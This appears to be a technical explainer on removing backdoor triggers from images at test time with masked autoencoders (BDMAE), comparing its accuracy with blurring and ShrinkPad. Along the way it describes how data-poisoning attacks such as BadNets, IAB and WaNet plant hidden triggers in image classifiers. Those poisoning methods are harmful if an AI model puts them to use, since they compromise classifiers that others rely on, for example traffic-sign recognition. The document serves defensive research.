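# Removing Backdoor Triggers at Test Time with Masked Autoencoders, and the Cost in Clean Accuracy

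## Backdoored image classifiers and defending them at test time

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training. The backdoored network labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose.

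Backdoors are a risk for anyone who relies on a classifier that somebody else trained. One defence is to leave the classifier unchanged and clean every image before classifying it. Mask-and-restore defences hide the parts of the image most likely to contain a trigger and use a second network, a masked autoencoder, to redraw them from what remains visible. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main method of this kind, BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder). This cleaning also changes images without a trigger, and the classifier may then misclassify some of them.

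### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that most later ones build on. In its setting, a user pays an outside party to train a network or downloads a trained one from a public repository. The user accepts the network if it is accurate enough on a private set of validation images. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but misclassifies images that contain the trigger.

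Poisoning the training data achieves both. The trainer picks some training images at random, makes copies with the trigger stamped on them, gives the copies the attacker's target label, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The network learns the ordinary task and also learns to predict the target label when the trigger is present.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one version the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they ran all 90 attacks that make the network label one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits got a label other than the attacker's. Validation images don't contain the trigger, so testing on them does not reveal the backdoor.

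Their second experiment used a detector for US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

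An attacker doesn't need to control training to plant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few images to the training set. Around 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90% against a face recognition system.

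### What a trigger looks like

Sun and colleagues write a triggered image as

Φ(x) = (1 − b) ⊙ x + b ⊙ θ

where x is the clean image and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask b is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern θ supplies the trigger's colours. Where b is 0, the original pixel survives; where b is 1, the pixel from θ replaces it. Both b and θ may differ from one image to the next. A defender who knew b could remove the trigger completely by blanking out those pixels, and would then only have to decide what to put in their place.

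The simplest trigger is a small patch in a fixed position, as in BadNets. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested a random 2×2 patch on 32×32 images (4 of 1,024 pixels) and a 9×9 patch on 256×256 images (about 0.1% of the area). They poisoned 5% of the training data.

A defender who suspects that part of an image is a fixed trigger patch can paste it onto other images and check whether they all switch to the same label. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced an attack, usually abbreviated IAB, that defeats this test. It trains a generator network alongside the classifier to make a different trigger for each image. Some training images carry a trigger made for another image but keep their true labels, so the classifier learns to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded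 on 99.32% of images with their own trigger, while the classifier labelled 88.16% correctly when the trigger came from another image. The triggers are irregular coloured curves or shapes, often in several fragments, so no single small rectangle covers them.

In BadNets, a poisoned picture of a dog might carry the label "bird", and anyone who inspects the training data can spot the mistake. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. At first this failed, because the network could classify those images from their real content without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues then distorted the images slightly to make them harder to classify, which pushed the network to rely on the trigger. Training pipelines often flip and crop images at random, so they placed a small black-and-white pattern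 in all four corners, where it survives both operations and leaves a defender with four separate regions to find.

Blended triggers cover the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed each image x with a second picture k according to α·k + (1 − α)·x, where the blend ratio α sets how visible k is. In the earlier formula, the mask equals α at every pixel instead of 0 or 1. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as k. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2 for noise and 0.1 for cartoons. Sun and colleagues, however, use the name "Blended" for an invisible patch of noise in the lower right corner, so their results under that name do not show how BDMAE handles a blend over the full image.

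The last kind of trigger bends the image very slightly instead of adding content to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements on a coarse grid, 4×4 in the experiments, interpolates them into a smooth field over the whole image, and shifts every pixel accordingly. Networks trained only on such images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so Nguyen and Tran added training images with other, random warps and the correct labels, which forced the networks to learn the specific warp. In a test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images passed as genuine, against 8.7% of images with patches and 1.4% of blended ones.

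Patches, IAB curves and corner checkerboards are local triggers, which occupy a small part of the image, while full-image blends and warps are global. BDMAE targets local triggers, and a method that searches for suspicious patches has no particular patch to find in a warped image.

### Where a defender can intervene

Researchers commonly sort defences by the stage at which they act. During training, a defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned images. After training, a defender can inspect or repair the network. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type, computes for each label the smallest pattern that would make the network assign that label to any clean image, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Such methods generally need the network's weights and some clean images. A test-time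 defence acts on each input as it arrives and leaves the network unchanged.

The choice of defense depends on how the user obtained the classifier, according to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Someone who trains a network on a third party's dataset can clean the data. Someone who downloads a trained network can prune or retrain it. A customer of a cloud service can do none of these, because the customer only sends images to the provider's programming interface (API) and gets predictions back. Providers often conceal the weights to protect private data and intellectual property. The customer can still process each image before sending it.

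This is the black-box setting. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) defines it strictly, so that the defender can only query the model and has no training data, weights, clean validation images or prior knowledge of the trigger. *BDFirewall* (2025) presents a black-box defence for machine learning services, but Yu and colleagues object that it falls short of this standard because it needs clean images to calibrate its detection thresholds. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) proposes a test-time filter for incoming images that is not black-box, because it locates the trigger using gradients computed inside the classifier.

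### Rejecting an input or recovering its label

A test-time defence can detect a triggered image without repairing it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) overlays other image patterns on the incoming image and compares the predicted labels. Predictions for a clean image vary with the overlay, while those for a triggered image tend to stay on the attacker's label, which reveals the trigger. The operator can then discard the image, but still does not know what it showed.

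Discarding a suspect input is sometimes not possible. Doan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a stop sign with a trigger on it. The car has to act in time, and rejecting the image does not settle whether it should brake. The car instead needs purification, which changes the input so that the trigger stops working while the content stays recognisable. Doan and colleagues found that classifying images with the suspect region removed lowered performance by as much as 10%, so they filled the gap with a generative network before classification.

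Sun and colleagues combine purification with the strictest form of black-box access and call the result blind defence. Images arrive one at a time, and for each image x the defender must produce a purified version ρ(x) that the classifier f labels correctly. The defender may query f but sees only the predicted label, not probabilities, so a query shows whether an alteration changed the label but not how close it came to doing so. The defender has no clean images from the task for comparison and does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or whether the image has a trigger.

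That last condition makes accuracy on clean images central. A defender who cannot tell which images are safe has to run all of them through the procedure, even when the classifier has no backdoor. Any damage to clean images therefore affects every user.

### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the classifier labels correctly after the defence has processed them. Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered images that receive their true label after the defence. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that still receive the attacker's label. Turner and colleagues count only images whose true label differs from the target, since an airplane classified as "airplane" is no evidence of an attack when "airplane" is the target. "BA" means accuracy on backdoored images in Sun and colleagues' tables, but benign accuracy, on clean images, in Li and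 colleagues' survey.

Take 100 invented test photographs, none of which shows an airplane, and an attacker whose target label is "airplane". Without triggers, the undefended classifier labels 94 of them correctly. If it labels 92 correctly once a defence has processed them, clean accuracy is 92% and the defence has cost two percentage points. Now stamp the trigger on all 100 and compare two defences:

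| | True label | "Airplane" | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Defence A | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Defence B | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Both defences reduce the attack success rate from 99% to 5%. Triggered accuracy is 90% for A and 50% for B, because B damages the images so badly that the classifier cannot recognise many of them. In the extreme case, a filter that replaced every image with a grey square could reduce the attack success rate to zero but would be useless.

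The gap also appears in real tests. When Sun and colleagues strongly blurred CIFAR-10 images with IAB triggers, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 8.4%, but only 53.1% of the images got their true label. More than a third got a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's.

### Early autoencoder filters

Defenses that pass inputs through a reconstruction network are nearly as old as the study of backdoors. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form. One trained only on normal images should rebuild normal images well and anything unusual badly. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, placed an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier that they treated as a black box. The autoencoder made 90.2% of the triggers ineffective and lowered accuracy on legitimate digits by about 2%. They compared it with an anomaly detector,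 which caught 99.8% of triggers but also flagged 12.2% of legitimate inputs, and with retraining, which stopped 94.1% of triggers but required access to the weights. The triggers were whole images of a printed "4" among handwritten digits, so the result is weak evidence of how well an autoencoder would remove a small patch from an otherwise normal photograph.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) tested an autoencoder as a defense against trigger patches whose pattern and position change from image to image. On MNIST, the autoencoder defended successfully and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell by 4.8%. The attack success rate, which had been close to 100%, fell by only 25%, so most triggered images still got the attacker's label. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the detail in the photographs,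 which makes both clean and triggered images harder to reconstruct. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs every pixel, so it loses detail even where there is no trigger.

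## How a masked autoencoder redraws hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) can redraw chosen parts of an image that are hidden from it. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) developed it to train image-recognition networks without labels, by having them predict hidden patches. After training, they discarded the half of the network that draws pixels and kept the half that analyses the image. BDMAE needs both halves because it uses the redrawn patches.

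### From pixels to tokens and back

The MAE cuts a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of 196 squares, called tokens. Each token is 16×16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it holds 768 numbers.

During training, the procedure hides 147 of the 196 tokens (75%), chosen at random with equal probability. The encoder, which is the first half of the network, receives only the remaining 49. It turns each token into a vector, adds a code for the token's position in the grid, and passes the vectors through a series of Transformer blocks, which are layers that update each token's vector based on all the others.

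The second half, the decoder, works on the full grid of 196. At each hidden position it gets a placeholder, which is the same learned vector everywhere apart from the position code. The decoder is a smaller stack of Transformer blocks, and it outputs 768 pixel values for every token. Training then adjusts the whole network to reduce the mean squared error on the hidden tokens:

L = (1/147) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖² / 768

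The sum runs over only the hidden tokens, where xᵢ is the original content of token i and x̂ᵢ is the decoder's prediction.

Hiding three quarters of the image makes the task hard enough to be useful. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are often so alike that a network could fill a single gap by extending the colours and lines around it. That shortcut mostly fails when so much is missing, so the network has to learn what objects and scenes look like. BERT, a language model trained on a similar task, typically has only 15% of the words in its training text hidden.

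A trained MAE also works when a different proportion of the image is hidden. He et al. ran one on images with more than 75% hidden, and its reconstructions differed from the originals but were plausible. BDMAE hides a random 75% of the tokens when it starts looking for a trigger, and at most 25% when it produces the image for the final classification.

### Why a hidden trigger disappears

The encoder never receives the hidden patches, and the placeholders encode only their positions. The decoder therefore redraws each hidden patch using only the visible patches and what the network learned in training, so the hidden patch's original contents cannot affect the result.

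When several contents are possible, the squared error determines which one the decoder should draw. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of all the possibilities, weighted by how probable each is given the visible patches x_V:

x̂ᵢ = E[xᵢ | x_V]

Suppose an attacker has put a white square in a corner that otherwise shows blue sky. In ordinary photographs, a patch surrounded by blue sky is nearly always blue sky too, so the average is blue and the square disappears. A real network only approximates this average. Sun and colleagues found that images restored from random masks kept the content of the originals but differed in the trigger regions and in "some details". The argument holds only if the MAE itself has not learned the trigger, and it may have if an attacker has tampered with its weights.

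A trigger may survive if the mask hides only part of it. The visible part stays in the image, and the decoder can use it to predict the rest. If a white shape stops abruptly at the edge of a hidden patch, the most probable continuation is more white, so the decoder may redraw some of what the mask removed.

Whether a remnant of the trigger still activates the backdoor depends on the classifier. Sun and colleagues show a picture of a dog with an IAB trigger made of coloured curves. BDMAE removed the red curve but left a blue one, and the classifier still gave the right label.

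### The chance of hiding a whole trigger

BDMAE does not know at first where a trigger is, so it hides random tokens and checks whether the label changes. This works best when a mask covers the trigger completely. If the trigger touches k tokens, all 49 visible tokens must come from the other 196 − k, which happens with probability

P(k) = C(196 − k, 49) / C(196, 49) ≈ 0.75ᵏ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The approximation treats each token as if it had its own independent 75% chance of being hidden. It is slightly too high for larger triggers: for nine tokens it gives 7.5%, while the exact figure is 7.0%.

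The number of tokens a trigger touches depends on the size of the original image. CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, so BDMAE enlarges them sevenfold to fit the MAE. A 3×3 trigger becomes 21×21 pixels, which is wider than a 16-pixel token, so it touches at least two tokens in each direction. It touches four tokens in the bottom right corner, but six or nine in positions where it crosses two grid lines in one direction or both. Of the 900 possible positions, 484 give four tokens, 352 give six and 64 give nine.

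| Trigger on a 32×32 image | Size after enlargement | Tokens touched | Chance that one random mask hides all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1, in a corner | 7×7 | 1 | 75% |
| 2×2, in a corner | 14×14 | 1 | 75% |
| 3×3, in a corner | 21×21 | 4 | 32% |
| 3×3, in the least favourable position | 21×21 | 9 | 8% |
| 3×3 in each of the four corners | four of 21×21 | 16 | 1% |

The last row matches the label-consistent attack, which puts a checkerboard in every corner. Large images need no enlargement, but a trigger on them can also span several tokens. Sun and colleagues used 15×15 icons as triggers on 224×224 images. These icons fit inside one token only if they line up almost exactly with the grid, and in most positions they overlap four tokens.

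BDMAE improves these odds by drawing 25 random masks for each image. At least one mask is almost certain to hide a four-token trigger completely. The chance is about 85% for a nine-token trigger and about 20% for a sixteen-token trigger.

Sun and colleagues' experiment with checkerboard triggers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 fits this calculation. A reduced version of BDMAE that used only label changes worked well on a 1×1 trigger but got worse as the triggers grew, which they attribute to random masks no longer removing the whole trigger. The full method also uses a second trigger score, based on how much each part of the image differs from its restorations, and it worked at every size they tried.

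### Keeping the original pixels

The decoder outputs a complete image, including its own versions of the patches that were visible all along. Those versions are poor, because training never penalised errors there. He and colleagues point out that one can simply lay the original visible patches over the output. Sun and colleagues do this at the image's original size, so that the restored image is

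x̃ = m̃ ⊙ shrink(G(enlarge(x), m)) + (1 − m̃) ⊙ x

Here x is the incoming image, G is the MAE, and m is the 14×14 mask, with a 1 for every hidden token and a 0 for every visible one. The mask m̃ is m resized to the dimensions of x. The restored image takes the MAE's pixels where m̃ is 1 and keeps the pixels of x elsewhere. The equation has the same form as the one for stamping a trigger on an image, with the MAE's pixels in place of the attacker's pattern.

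This step prevents a good deal of damage to small images. Without it, an entire CIFAR-10 image would be enlarged, passed through a neural network and shrunk again, which could easily blur details one or two pixels wide. When Sun and colleagues applied a strong blur to clean CIFAR-10 images, classification accuracy fell from 93.3% to 63.6%. On traffic signs of the same size it fell only from 98.5% to 97.7%, so the harm depends on the task as well as the resolution.

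Stitching changes only the hidden area. If a CIFAR-10 image has a 3×3 trigger in the corner and the mask hides only the four tokens the trigger touches, those tokens cover about 21 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Nine belong to the trigger, and about 12 are real content that the MAE has to redraw. The other thousand or so pixels keep their original values. The counts are approximate because a token is about 2.3 original pixels wide, so its edges seldom line up with pixel edges.

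### What redrawing loses

The averaging that removes triggers also removes fine texture. If a hidden patch contains grass, the MAE can infer from the visible patches that it is green, but not where each blade lies. It therefore predicts the average of the possible arrangements, which is a smooth green area. *Masked Auto Encoders Meet Generative Adversarial Networks and Beyond* (2023) likewise attributes the blur to the squared-error loss. It also identifies a second weakness: the MAE's predictions for different hidden patches depend too little on one another. This becomes more serious as a larger share of the image is hidden.

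The arrangement of the hidden patches also affects how well an MAE redraws them. When He and colleagues hid large blocks instead of scattered patches during training, the MAEs had a higher training loss and drew blurrier images. Keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid produced sharper images. A trigger that covers several adjacent tokens leaves a block-shaped gap, which is harder to redraw than scattered patches, although the gap is usually much smaller than the blocks in that experiment.

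A classifier can often work without texture, but it is more likely to fail when the MAE replaces a small detail that distinguishes one class from another. If a mask covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign, the rest of the sign shows that a digit belongs there but not whether it was a 3 or an 8. The MAE may draw something between the two, or a clear but wrong digit. It can't distinguish such a detail from a trigger, because neither can be predicted from the visible patches. Mask-and-restore defences can lower clean accuracy in this way, so it matters which patches they hide.

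Sharper drawings would not solve this problem, because a realistic digit may still be the wrong one, and it might mislead a classifier more easily than a blurred digit would. According to *MAGE* (2023), the official MAE code repository also offers a version trained with an additional generative adversarial network (GAN) loss, which trains the model to fool a second network that is learning to tell generated images from real ones. This version draws much more realistic images than the original MAE, but its encoder is less useful for recognition. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output reached 64.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 75.1% for the original. The lower accuracy would not matter to a defender who uses only the drawings.

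### The Base and Large versions

Sun and colleagues use two MAEs from the official repository, Base and Large. Base has 12 Transformer blocks in its encoder, and Large has 24 wider ones. Kaiming He and colleagues report 86 million parameters for Base and 304 million for Large. They also trained a 632-million-parameter model, Huge, which the BDMAE experiments do not use.

Using finished weights saves the defender a large computation. Training Large for 1,600 passes through the data took 31 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Sun and colleagues' published code downloads the weights and uses them unchanged. Hugging Face, a widely used public model library, also hosts the Base version on its page *Vision Transformer (base-sized model) pre-trained with MAE*. Because the same weights serve every task, the defender doesn't need clean images from the classifier's own dataset, which a blind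 defence must do without.

The public weights were trained without labels on ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The MAE learned from those photographs what a hidden patch is likely to contain. This transfers to some extent to other datasets. An MAE trained on ImageNet also produced plausible content for photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, though the results sometimes differed from the originals. He and colleagues warn that the model reproduces biases in its training data and may generate content that does not exist.

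Three of the six datasets used to test BDMAE are subsets of ImageNet, the MAE's training data, so they provide little evidence of how well it handles other kinds of images. The other three contain CIFAR-10's small photographs, traffic signs and faces. On these, the MAE must restore enlarged low-resolution images or images from narrow categories in which small details separate the classes. The Large MAE generally gave slightly higher accuracy than the Base version, which Sun and colleagues attribute to better restorations.

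## Restoring the suspect patches, and how often the trigger is removed

BDMAE chooses which patches to redraw by giving each of the 196 tokens two trigger scores, both based on the 25 random masks. The image score compares the incoming image with its restorations, using a standard measure of how well two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. A trigger usually looks unlike what the MAE draws in its place, so its tokens score high. A token's label score is high if the classifier's predicted label often changes when a mask hides that token.

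At first both scores are noisy, and Sun and colleagues found them only slightly higher in the trigger region than elsewhere. BDMAE then refines each score over ten rounds. In each round, it hides half of the most suspicious tokens, restores the image and queries the classifier with the result. It chooses which tokens to hide partly at random, but favours those with high scores and those next to tokens already chosen, since the parts of a trigger often touch. If the label changes, BDMAE raises the hidden tokens' scores by a fixed amount and lowers the other suspicious tokens' scores by the same amount. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse.

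### From scores to a purified image

The last stage averages the image score S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the label score S⁽ˡ⁾ of every token:

S = (S⁽ⁱ⁾ + S⁽ˡ⁾) / 2

BDMAE then hides the tokens that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it more likely that the whole trigger is covered, but also replaces more of the real image. Sun and colleagues tried single thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on three randomly chosen tasks per dataset. Before refinement, only a narrow range of thresholds worked well, and that range differed from task to task. Refinement widened the range, but the best value still depends on the image resolution, the attack and the size of the trigger, and a blind defender has no clean images to tune it on.

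BDMAE therefore uses the five thresholds 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. For each threshold τ, it hides every token with S ≥ τ and has the MAE restore the image. A token with S = 0.62 is hidden in all five restorations, one with S = 0.52 in three, and one with S = 0.41 only in the last. If one of a token's two scores is zero, the other must be at least 0.8 for any mask to hide the token.

BDMAE fuses the five restorations into one purified image, which the classifier labels once. The smallest mask leaves the MAE the most surrounding content to use in the restoration, while the largest is the most likely to cover the whole trigger.

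### The 25% limit

Before restoring anything, BDMAE counts the tokens that the lowest threshold selects. If there are more than 49, which is 25% of the grid, it raises all five thresholds slightly and counts again, until the selection is within the limit. Sun and colleagues justify the limit by assuming that a trigger does not dominate the image. Because of the limit, BDMAE can't completely hide a trigger that touches more than 49 tokens.

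The limit matters most for detailed photographs with many possible labels. Hiding three quarters of such a photograph can change its predicted label even without a trigger, so tokens all over the image may get high label scores. With fixed thresholds, BDMAE would then redraw much of the picture.

Sun and colleagues tested this by switching the adjustment off. On ImageNet50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet, BDMAE with the Large MAE correctly labelled 69.7% of images with a 2×2 coloured trigger when the thresholds were fixed and 78.3% when they could rise. With one of the small icons as the trigger, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.2%. The attack success rate was below 1% in all four cases, so the fixed thresholds were already removing the triggers, and the adjustment improved accuracy by leaving more of the real image unchanged.

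When the scores are poor, however, the limit can leave parts of the trigger in the image. When BDMAE used only the image score, attacks with the same icon succeeded on 10.8% of images under fixed thresholds and 19.7% under adjustable ones, presumably because some of the tokens dropped from the mask contained parts of the trigger.

### Queries and MAE passes for each image

The algorithm listing and settings that Sun and colleagues published determine how much work each image takes:

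| Step | MAE passes | Classifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label the incoming image | 0 | 1 |
| Restore and label it under 25 random masks | 25 | 25 |
| Refine two scores, ten rounds each | 20 | 20 |
| Restore it at five thresholds | 5 | 0 |
| Label the purified image | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 47 |

The total is 49 queries if the refinement routine requests the incoming image's label again for each score instead of reusing the first one. A customer who pays a cloud service per prediction would pay for 47 to 49 predictions instead of one. Purifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about 470,000 queries and 500,000 MAE passes.

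The 25 random masks can be processed in parallel because they don't depend on one another, and so can the five final restorations. The refinement rounds for a given score have to run in sequence, because each starts from the scores the previous round produced. Later comparisons measured the resulting delay.

The 25 masks come in five repeats of five. Sun and colleagues found that two repeats were enough for the image score, because it varies little between restorations. The label score is noisier and benefits from all five. Ten refinement rounds were enough for all the triggers they examined.

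### Results on patch triggers

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, contain small images. VGGFace2 contains photographs of faces, and ImageNet10, ImageNet50 and ImageNet100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes. For each of the two small-image datasets, the researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet, a standard type of image-recognition network, from scratch. For the others, they adapted a pretrained 50-layer ResNet. They poisoned 10% of the training data and repeated each attack 14 times on the small images and 6 times on the large ones, varying the target label or the network's initial weights. They used the same BDMAE settings throughout.

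The main tests used BadNets patches. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, these were white or coloured squares one to three pixels wide. On VGGFace2 they were five small icons, and on the ImageNet subsets they were three coloured squares and three icons. The table gives triggered accuracy, averaged over each dataset's triggers. Its second column gives the undefended classifier's accuracy on images without triggers, which is roughly the best that removing a trigger could achieve.

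| Dataset | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BDMAE with Base | Trigger, BDMAE with Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 0.9% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 1.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5% | 9.7% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0% | 0.5% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 0.2% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

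With the Large MAE, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.0% to about 1%. It fell to about 1% on GTSRB, 2.2% on VGGFace2 and 3.9% on ImageNet10. On ImageNet100, the single-pixel trigger succeeded on 0.5% of images and one of the icons on 0.4%.

BDMAE therefore removes patch triggers about as reliably on ImageNet100 as on CIFAR-10, but recovers fewer true labels. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on triggered images is within 2.2 percentage points of the undefended classifier's accuracy on trigger-free images. On ImageNet100 the gap is 8.4 points, and surviving triggers can account for only a small part of that gap. Most of the remaining errors must come from content that the MAE redrew wrongly. Such redrawing errors also lower clean accuracy, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on ImageNet100.

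The choice of MAE also matters more on the harder datasets. Large beats Base by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.0 on both ImageNet50 and ImageNet100. Better reconstruction helps more when the mask covers up to a quarter of a detailed image than when it covers a few tokens of a small one.

Results varied between triggers. With the Large MAE on VGGFace2, triggered accuracy ranged from 87.0% to 93.5% across the five icons. In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues also tested attacks on VGG16, an older type of network, using face images. Triggered accuracy there ranged from 80.8% to 88.8%, and the attack using the icon with the lowest accuracy still succeeded on 10.8% of images. Without the defence, the network labelled about 91.6% of trigger-free faces correctly.

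### Results by trigger size

Trigger size affects the two scores differently. With a single coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues obtained these results with the Base MAE:

| Scores used | Triggered accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image score only | 73.4% | 20.0% |
| Label score only | 91.0% | 0.5% |
| Both | 90.7% | 0.6% |

The image score does badly with a one-pixel trigger because the pixel fills so little of its token. After the sevenfold enlargement, it covers a 7×7 square of a 16×16 token, or about 19% of the area, so most of the token still matches its restoration. The label score does not depend on how the trigger looks. Hiding that one token is enough to change the prediction, and each random mask has a 75% chance of hiding it. With a 3×3 coloured square as the trigger, the image score alone gave 90.1% triggered accuracy and a 2.9% attack success rate.

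The single-pixel trigger is relatively even smaller on a 224×224 photograph, where it makes up 1 of the 256 pixels in a token. With the image score alone, accuracy on triggered ImageNet50 images was 48.3%, and 34.1% of images still got the attacker's label. With the label score alone, accuracy was 77.0%, and 1.4% of images got the attacker's label.

The image score helps BDMAE with larger triggers, which random masks often fail to cover, as in the checkerboard experiment described earlier. On ImageNet50 with the Large MAE, however, the label score alone gave slightly higher triggered accuracy than both scores together, with 77.0% against 75.3% for the single pixel and 78.7% against 74.2% for one of the icons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size therefore gives up a few points of accuracy on small triggers for protection against large ones.

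### Curves, corners and invisible noise

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on three harder attacks whose triggers do not form one visible patch. Random masks almost never hide all four corner checkerboards of the label-consistent attack, but BDMAE still raised triggered accuracy on GTSRB from 5.3% to more than 93%, close to the undefended classifier's 95.8% on clean signs. The image score does not require one mask to cover the whole trigger, because each corner differs from its restoration whether or not the other corners are hidden. In the score maps for one such sign, the four corners contrast only weakly with the rest at first but stand out clearly after ten rounds of refinement.

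IAB triggers were harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, where they are irregular curves, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 10.5% with the Base MAE and 13.0% with Large. Triggered accuracy was 81.8% and 80.0%, about ten points lower than with patches. On GTSRB, where the IAB triggers are patches of colour, the attack still succeeded on 21.4% of images with Base and 27.4% with Large, so triggered accuracy with Large cannot have exceeded 72.6%. Sun and colleagues describe BDMAE's accuracies on all three attacks as "consistently high", which does not fit this result.

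Large did worse than Base against IAB on both datasets, although it restores images better. This may be because IAB triggers come in several fragments, and the mask may miss some of them. A model that is better at continuing visible shapes might then redraw more of the fragments the mask covered. If so, a stronger restorer would not always make the defence safer.

The third attack blends a faint patch of noise into the lower right corner. On ImageNet10, the undefended classifier gave the attacker's label to 68.4% of the triggered images and the true label to 28.4%. BDMAE with Large changed these figures to 14.3% and 73.1%. Shrinking the image and padding its edges worked better, with 4.8% and 83.3%. A defense can easily disrupt a faint pattern without locating it, and the faintness probably makes the pattern harder to detect with the image score.

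All these triggers are local. In later tests that included global triggers, Yu and colleagues measured average attack success rates between 26.2% and 40.3% after applying BDMAE.

### When part of the trigger remains

The trigger scores help explain why the classifier labelled the earlier dog picture correctly even though BDMAE had removed only the red curve of the trigger and left the blue one. During refinement, a token's score rises when hiding it, together with others, changes the label. The scores of the red curve's tokens therefore rise if hiding that curve restores the label "dog", while those of the blue curve's tokens fall if hiding it alone leaves the attacker's label in place. As a result, refinement concentrates, as Sun and colleagues point out, on the parts of the trigger that activate the backdoor, and these may be only some of the visible marks.

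Partial removal may work better against IAB because IAB trains the network to ignore triggers that do not match the image. A trigger that has lost one of its curves no longer matches exactly, so the network may ignore it too. A backdoor trained to respond to fragments of its trigger would not have this weakness.

When only part of the trigger is removed and the classifier still answers correctly, the defender cannot tell how close the remaining curve came to activating the backdoor, because the classifier returns only a label. In the IAB results on GTSRB, enough of the trigger survived on many images to activate the backdoor.

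## Other ways to clean an input before classification

BDMAE uses about 47 queries to choose which patches of an image to redraw, and leaves at least three quarters of the tokens unchanged. Other defences either change the whole image without searching or search in a different way. They also differ in how they damage images without a trigger.

### Transformations and masks without a restorer

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Sun and colleagues used a 3×3 grid of bell-curve weights, with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels for a weak blur and 1.0 for a strong one. A pixel keeps about 62% of its own value under the weak blur and about 20% under the strong one. A single bright trigger pixel fades into its surroundings, but so does any real detail one or two pixels wide. On a 224×224 photograph, the same three-pixel-wide grid removes less detail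 but barely changes the shape of a 15-pixel trigger icon.

ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size, placing the smaller picture at a random position. A backdoor trained on a trigger of one size in one place may not respond when both change. With 8 pixels of padding in each dimension, a 32×32 picture shrinks to 24×24 and loses 44% of its pixels. The object also becomes smaller and moves off-centre, and the padding adds black borders that may not have appeared in the classifier's training data. PhysicalBA, an attack from the same group as ShrinkPad, resists this defence by applying such transformations to the triggers during training.

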